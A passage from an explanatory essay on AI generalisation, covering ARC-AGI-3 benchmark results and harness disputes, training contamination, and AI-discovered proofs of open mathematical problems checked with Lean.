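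The reference player is fairly good, roughly the third-best of five people who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, the score for completing every level with about 44% more actions than the reference player.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why newer models were still below 1%. The models often recognised what an action did without working out what it was for. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 had worked out how to rotate a container and pour paint by its sixth action, but never worked out that copying a picture required lining up the container first. Models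 also mistook new games for famous ones. For example, GPT-5.5 confused a game about combining keys with Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Similarly, models given altered logic puzzles had answered the well-known originals.

Scores then rose very quickly. The harness, the software that connects a model to a game, strongly affects the score, so the table gives two scores where the foundation has tested a model with both kinds of harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

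| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 per game. Measured by number of actions, the model learns a new game more efficiently than most people, but at a much higher price.

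### Long reasoning and training at test time

Models made their first big gains when they began to reason at length before answering. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, however much text they had trained on. A reasoning model can propose a rule, compare it with each example and try another if it fails, as a person would with the coloured rows. The gains are good evidence that models can generalise by applying a familiar procedure to an unfamiliar rule. They don't show that the models learned the procedure from anything other than ARC puzzles, though. Beger and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

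The 53.5% score in 2024 came from test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters for the puzzle it is solving. With three example pairs, it can hide the output of one pair, practise predicting it from the other two, and then do the same with each of the others. Recolouring or rotating all the grids in the same way gives many more exercises. This training uses only information given to every solver, so it is the kind of quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure, although in the narrowest sense it adds the puzzle to the training distribution. The small networks trained on letter strings had also learned a new combination of operations from very few examples.

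Most systems that use this technique start from a network already trained on many other puzzles. CompressARC is the clearest exception. It uses no pretraining or outside data, and looks for the shortest description of the one puzzle it has to solve. ARC Prize reports scores of roughly 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Contamination can't explain any of those correct answers, although CompressARC's designers chose a method that suits grids.

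### Programs that check a rule

A system can also write its proposed rule as a program and run it on the examples, which exposes the two wrong rules for the coloured rows. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. SOAR, a newer system, has a language model write the programs and then fine-tunes the model on its own attempts, so later searches start from better guesses. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without hand-written operations or a dataset of solutions. ARC Prize (2025) considered such repeated cycles of proposing and correcting the main advance of that year.

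The same idea works for games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the game so far and use it to plan moves. The score was about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are probably slightly inflated, because games that scored below 80 got a second run with a different model or setting, and the better score counted. They also come from the public games, which are easier.

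Checking makes a correct answer much stronger evidence that the system found a rule that works, because it rejects remembered patterns that don't fit the examples. The coding agents that built their own tools for Brainfuck had a similar advantage. Checking doesn't extend the range of rules a system can generate, which still depends on the model's training or, in the older systems, on the list of operations that people supplied.

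### Training on similar puzzles

The last source of gains worries the foundation most. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. Each hidden puzzle is still new, but it may now be close to many in the training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says the foundation believes this has happened to both grid versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its example is Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose written reasoning used ARC's numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is convincing evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

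Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours on one graphics card. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. A model trained on nothing else can therefore do well on the first version if it practises on enough similar puzzles, so a high score there is weak evidence of general reasoning. Part of the fall to 17% must come from harder puzzles, since people find the second version much harder too.

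There are signs of the same thing in the games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model quadrupled the record. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller, and it only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though the results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

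So not all four sources of gains can be classed as purely generalisation or purely wider training. Fields Model's 91.25% and Astra's 99.9% come from puzzles or games the systems had not seen. That rules out simple recall, but the systems could still have practised on very similar ones.

### What a correct grid shows

A model might also answer correctly using a rule that it can't use in any other way. Beger and colleagues tested this by giving five models from early 2026 five more tasks based on the rule of each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle. The models had to write the rule as a program, identify which of five new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. In the coloured-row puzzle, for example, an output of red, green, green means the grey cells were on the left, right and right.

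The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the original puzzles, and the other two solved 63% and 73%. The models passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand.

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for someone who understands the rule. Someone with a 90% chance of passing each test, with independent errors, would pass all five only about 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline alongside their results. But they did not give people the same five tests, and they ran most of the models at low reasoning settings. The results do show that these models' grasp of a rule was unreliable. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both. The very low scores on the new puzzles are consistent with familiarity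 having helped on the old ones, although the new puzzles were also somewhat harder.

### The dispute over harnesses

A person sees an ARC grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as a string of numbers, row by row. In a 64 × 64 frame, a cell and the one directly below it are at least 64 numbers apart. Some critics suspect that low scores are partly due to this format. Cognizant's small model kept the two-dimensional layout, and its developers say this is one reason it did so well.

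The foundation replied that the format can't be the obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. A team at Duke University had built a harness that let a model search its own history with code. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% with the same frames as input, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but don't carry over to others, and it excluded harnesses from its official scores.

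The first conclusion looks right, and Astra's later scores support it. The second is doubtful. According to the report itself, the Duke team had worked with three public games, neither of these two among them, and had no access to the rest. The harness therefore seems to have generalised to one new game and failed on another.

OpenAI then challenged the official setup in July, pointing out that the foundation's software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 frames. With the reasoning retained and old material summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

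The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. That comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score came from the harder hidden games. Sol officially scored 7.8% on those games, and tripling that would give about 23%.

Chollet replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the cost and settings are reported. Since September the foundation has published scores both with the standard harness and with provider adapters. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than at the highest setting in the standard harness. TNW also corrects its earlier comparison between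 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% without it.

The adapter score seems the better measure of generalisation, because the adapter supplies no information about the games, and a person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would do badly too. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but its score partly measures how well a model copes with losing its memory.

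The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of artificial general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will instead contain tasks that require new ideas. AI systems have already begun to produce such ideas in mathematics.

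## Proofs of open mathematical problems

No training text can contain the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. A famous open problem is therefore a cleaner test than an ARC puzzle, because a developer can generate millions of puzzles much like the hidden ones, but nobody can supply solved problems that closely resemble the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists have also worked on the famous problems for decades, so a published solution is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One weakness, shared with every newly written task, is that a new proof may use only existing ideas.

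AI systems began to solve open mathematical problems in large numbers in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

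### The determinant and the permanent

VP ≠ VNP concerns the number of steps that certain calculations need. The central example is a pair of formulas that turn a matrix, a square table of numbers, into a single number. If a 2 × 2 matrix has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, then

determinant = ad - bc

permanent = ad + bc

A larger matrix has one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 13 × 13 matrix already has more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

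Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change a matrix's determinant, and this can make the determinant quicker to compute. For example, the matrix with top row 1, 2 and bottom row 3, 4 has determinant 1 × 4 - 2 × 3 = -2. Subtracting three times the top row from the bottom row changes the bottom row to 0, -2. One of the two products is now zero, so the determinant is 1 × -2 = -2, as before. Creating enough zeros this way lets us compute a 13 × 13 determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions.

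The same trick fails for the permanent because it changes the value, from 4 + 6 = 10 for the first matrix to -2 for the second. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant showed that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

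VP contains the formulas that a computer can work out using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the matrix size n, such as n³. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains VP, and over ordinary numbers the permanent is one of its hardest members. Proving VP ≠ VNP therefore means proving that no method, including those nobody has thought of, can compute the permanent within VP's limit on operations.

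Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the exact bound in a run of blog posts headed by Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

steps, for some constant c. On the right-hand side, the power of n is itself growing. When log n is 27 the power is 3c, and when log n is 1,000 it is 10c, so it eventually passes any fixed power. It grows extremely slowly, and the bound is far below 2ⁿ, but the conjecture asked for no more than this.

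The result doesn't settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Fortnow explains that calculations restricted to addition and multiplication could be much less powerful than those an ordinary computer can do.

### The human part in the two proofs

People contributed very little to the VP ≠ VNP proof beyond posing the question and developing the earlier theory. According to NDTV, an internal research version of Claude discovered the proof. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Claude is the only named author of the 70-page paper, which comes with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The paper also covers a second formula, which counts round trips through a network, and calculations that only approximate the permanent. OpenAI's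 proof followed about six hours later and used a partly different approach, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

The Riemann hypothesis involved more human guidance. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly one half. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, for which a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes, with an error of only 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis holds, the error for numbers up to x is less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) once x is past a few thousand. This limit is about 1.1 million for the first trillion numbers, and Schoenfeld's formula is now guaranteed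 to hold however far one counts.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the approach to a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers.

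Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. A zero is repeated if the derivative is also zero there. For example, x² has a double zero at 0, where its derivative, 2x, is also zero. Whole numbers such as 12 have no useful derivative, so the argument has no direct counterpart for them.

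The new proof replaces those repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Accounts differ on who found this step. Freedom Bunker credits Claude. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out the length it needed. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) likewise says Claude suggested setting the length to √X, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. All three quote Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, so the division of credit may well change as people study the proof.

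### Where the ideas came from

In Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes the main ingredients of the proof of VP ≠ VNP, all of which have a long history. The proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory developed in the 1980s out of work on faster matrix multiplication, to split the problem into two cases. One case is handled by a rank argument. Such arguments usually show that a short calculation can only produce tables with a lot of redundancy, while the target has very little. The other case uses diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so that it can't be on the list. Fortnow published a survey of diagonalization in 2000.

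The literature therefore contained the parts of the proof, but no reason to combine them for this problem. The best-known plan of attack, by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni, used algebraic geometry and representation theory, whereas Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. A model that simply continued the literature in the most probable direction would have followed Mulmuley and Sohoni's plan. GPT-4 made that sort of mistake when it decoded "owl" as the more probable "own".

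The Riemann proof drew on more distant areas of mathematics, taking a method that worked in one branch and rebuilding its crucial step with tools from another. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, compared the result to a Rosetta Stone because the proof, if understood, would complete a dictionary between branches that had been only partly connected. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a similar case with an older system. In December 2025, Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones.

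The best candidate for an idea without precedent is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the October release. The conjecture is about long lists of equations of the form x - y = b, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The conjecture is that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

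Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with several other specialists and with GPT-6 Astra. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reproduces an abstract in which she identifies the innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". She called it "some alien craziness" on the night of the release. A code here is a way of writing out an answer with so much repetition that a checker can catch a false one by reading only a few places. Specialists had long relied on two others, the long code and the short code.

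Yet its name includes the Hadamard code, which is in every textbook on the subject, and tests with added noise are an old tool too. The construction looks related to known ones, but so different from the usual ones that an expert didn't recognise the connection. Human inventions often look like that too, and it is hard to say what completely unprecedented mathematics would be, since a proof has to start from things already defined.

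A new idea that works repeatedly would be a stronger sign of generalisation, and there is some evidence of this. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. One of those results establishes how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices must grow with n. OpenAI had shown in October that the number of steps need grow only as n^2.25, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. In November it proved that no method built from the four arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent.

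### How a proof checker rescues rare ideas

These results don't show that the models' ideas are usually good. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly 10% of them, using about three hours of heavy computation per solved problem. If the failed attempts took equally long, each solution required about 30 hours of computation in total, which is very little for a problem that researchers had worked on for years. But OpenAI also needed a way to distinguish the successful attempts from the roughly 90% that failed.

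In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that this used to be laborious because proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work. Lean needs every step, and its library contained only a tiny fraction of mathematics. The VP ≠ VNP proof needed about 1,000 lines of code for each page of the paper.

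The kernel is small enough for other programmers to write their own versions, and Lean (2026) lists several. If one version accepts a proof and another rejects it, one of them has a bug. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed three independent checkers, according to Root.cz. A reader then has to examine only the theorem's statement and its definitions, since the checkers have verified the other tens of thousands of lines.

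Such a system can succeed by making many attempts, even if each one is unlikely to work. If a model has a good idea once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one good idea in 5,000 attempts is above 99%. The system needs a reliable checker to pick out the good attempts, because otherwise it has 5,000 plausible-looking proofs, of which about five are right.

Checking each step separately helps even more. If a proof needs 20 intermediate results and the model proves each one correctly in one attempt out of ten, it will get the whole proof right about once in 10²⁰ passes. If it can check each result and repeat only the ones that failed, it needs about ten attempts for each, or 200 in all. Errors compounded in the same way in long sequences of list operations, which made them so hard for small models, but here the checker catches each error before later steps rely on it.

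Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean over about eleven days in August 2026. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The theorem was proved in the 1990s, so Claude did not have to discover a proof. It proved about 30,300 smaller theorems during the run, and the final proof used about 29,500 of them.

Developers can also use the checker's output as the reward in reinforcement learning, though such training can't strengthen an approach the model never tries. A checker can establish that an intermediate result is true but not that it is worth proving, so a person or model has to choose which intermediate results to pursue. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the setting, and in the VP ≠ VNP proof, Claude apparently chose everything.

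Fortnow observed on Computational Complexity (2026) that by September people no longer had to write Lean code themselves, any more than they had to write ordinary programs. That removed the main difficulty in checking proofs. But only some of the 372 results in the October release came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI had to retract its claim of progress on the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, because of a sign error. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on such an error.

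Experts disagree about how far AI proofs can go. In June, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity (2026) that there were hundreds of failed attempts for every AI proof, and a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Clay Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. AI crossed that chasm in five months. Fortnow still expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, because there is no good approach to start from. But in November, according to Root.cz, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. Fortnow's reason deserves some weight despite his failed forecast, because a checker can only select among approaches that a system generates. P ≠ NP was also missing from OpenAI's October list, which Aaronson said was "surely not for lack of trying".

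### Work without an automatic check

Much research can't be checked automatically. Suppose a company asks a model to study its sales data and write a report on whatever matters most. The model might reuse a familiar analysis and submit its first attempt. If it made several attempts, it might pick a weak one, and no check would reveal the mistake.

If the report turned out much worse than the proofs, part of the difference, though perhaps not all, could be that proofs are easier to check. A model that relies on its first attempt does badly if only one attempt in ten is good, and making more attempts doesn't help if the model then picks a bad one. Lean fixes both problems by checking each attempted proof, so the model can keep trying until one passes.

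But that comparison would change several things at once. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof came from an internal research model, while the company would probably be using a public one. Solving a tenth of a list of famous problems is also a major achievement, whereas an employee who did only a tenth of the work acceptably would soon lose the job. Finally, a mathematical problem specifies exactly what counts as an answer, but a request for "whatever matters most" leaves that partly to the model's judgement.

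The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and the paper explaining it make a better comparison, because the same OpenAI model wrote both, on the same subject and at the same date. Lean could check only the proof, which was correct. Moshkovitz wrote to Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and little discussion of why earlier results applied. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. Alpöge released it only as Lean code, 17 million lines according to Fortnow's blog, because the machine-written draft for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge considered it unreadable.

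In an October post on Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler made the same complaint about the October papers and said he wants models to get much better at simplifying their arguments. But an anonymous mathematician on the same site reports that GPT explains a proof extremely well if someone asks it to go step by step. The model apparently has the ability, but nothing makes it use that ability unprompted. This fits the checkability account fairly well, because a reader who asks questions and rejects muddled answers is a kind of slow checker.

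Checkability therefore probably explains a good part of the gap between the proofs and their explanations, though nobody yet knows how much. One could measure this by giving one model the same open problems with and without Lean's feedback and counting how often the proof it rates highest is correct.

### A model that knows only the physics of 1911

Physics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Strassler points out that an AI system could invent seven theories of quantum gravity, but only experiments can show which one describes our universe, and they can take a very long time. Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in his introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, an interview with the quantum computing pioneer. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because the stars ought then to shift slightly during the year, and nobody managed to measure that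 shift until 1838. Patel also notes that science has clearly advanced faster than such tests alone would allow, so scientists must have had other ways of recognising a good theory.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can generalise beyond its training data. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Later discoveries would be outside the training data, provided the developers excluded later editions, modern introductions and wrongly dated scans.

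A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the model might simply be weak. The removal experiments' control would help here too. It is a second model trained on the same amount of text, but with later physics included. If the second model couldn't follow general relativity either, the first model's failure would not be evidence about extrapolation.

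Deriving general relativity from work available by 1911 would resemble the VP ≠ VNP proof more than it might seem to, because the parts were already in print. Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces more than fifty years earlier.

A new theory of gravity could even be checked against a known discrepancy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and general relativity gives that figure without any adjustment. But a single number is a weak check, because different formulas can match it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had accounted for the same discrepancy by changing the power of the distance in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016. A system searching for any formula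 consistent with the data could have stopped there, much as the orbit networks learned whatever predicted the next position.

Einstein's 1911 paper predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half of what general relativity gives. No measurement made by then could have shown the figure was wrong. Astronomers photographed the stars around an eclipsed Sun in 1919, and their results favoured the larger value.
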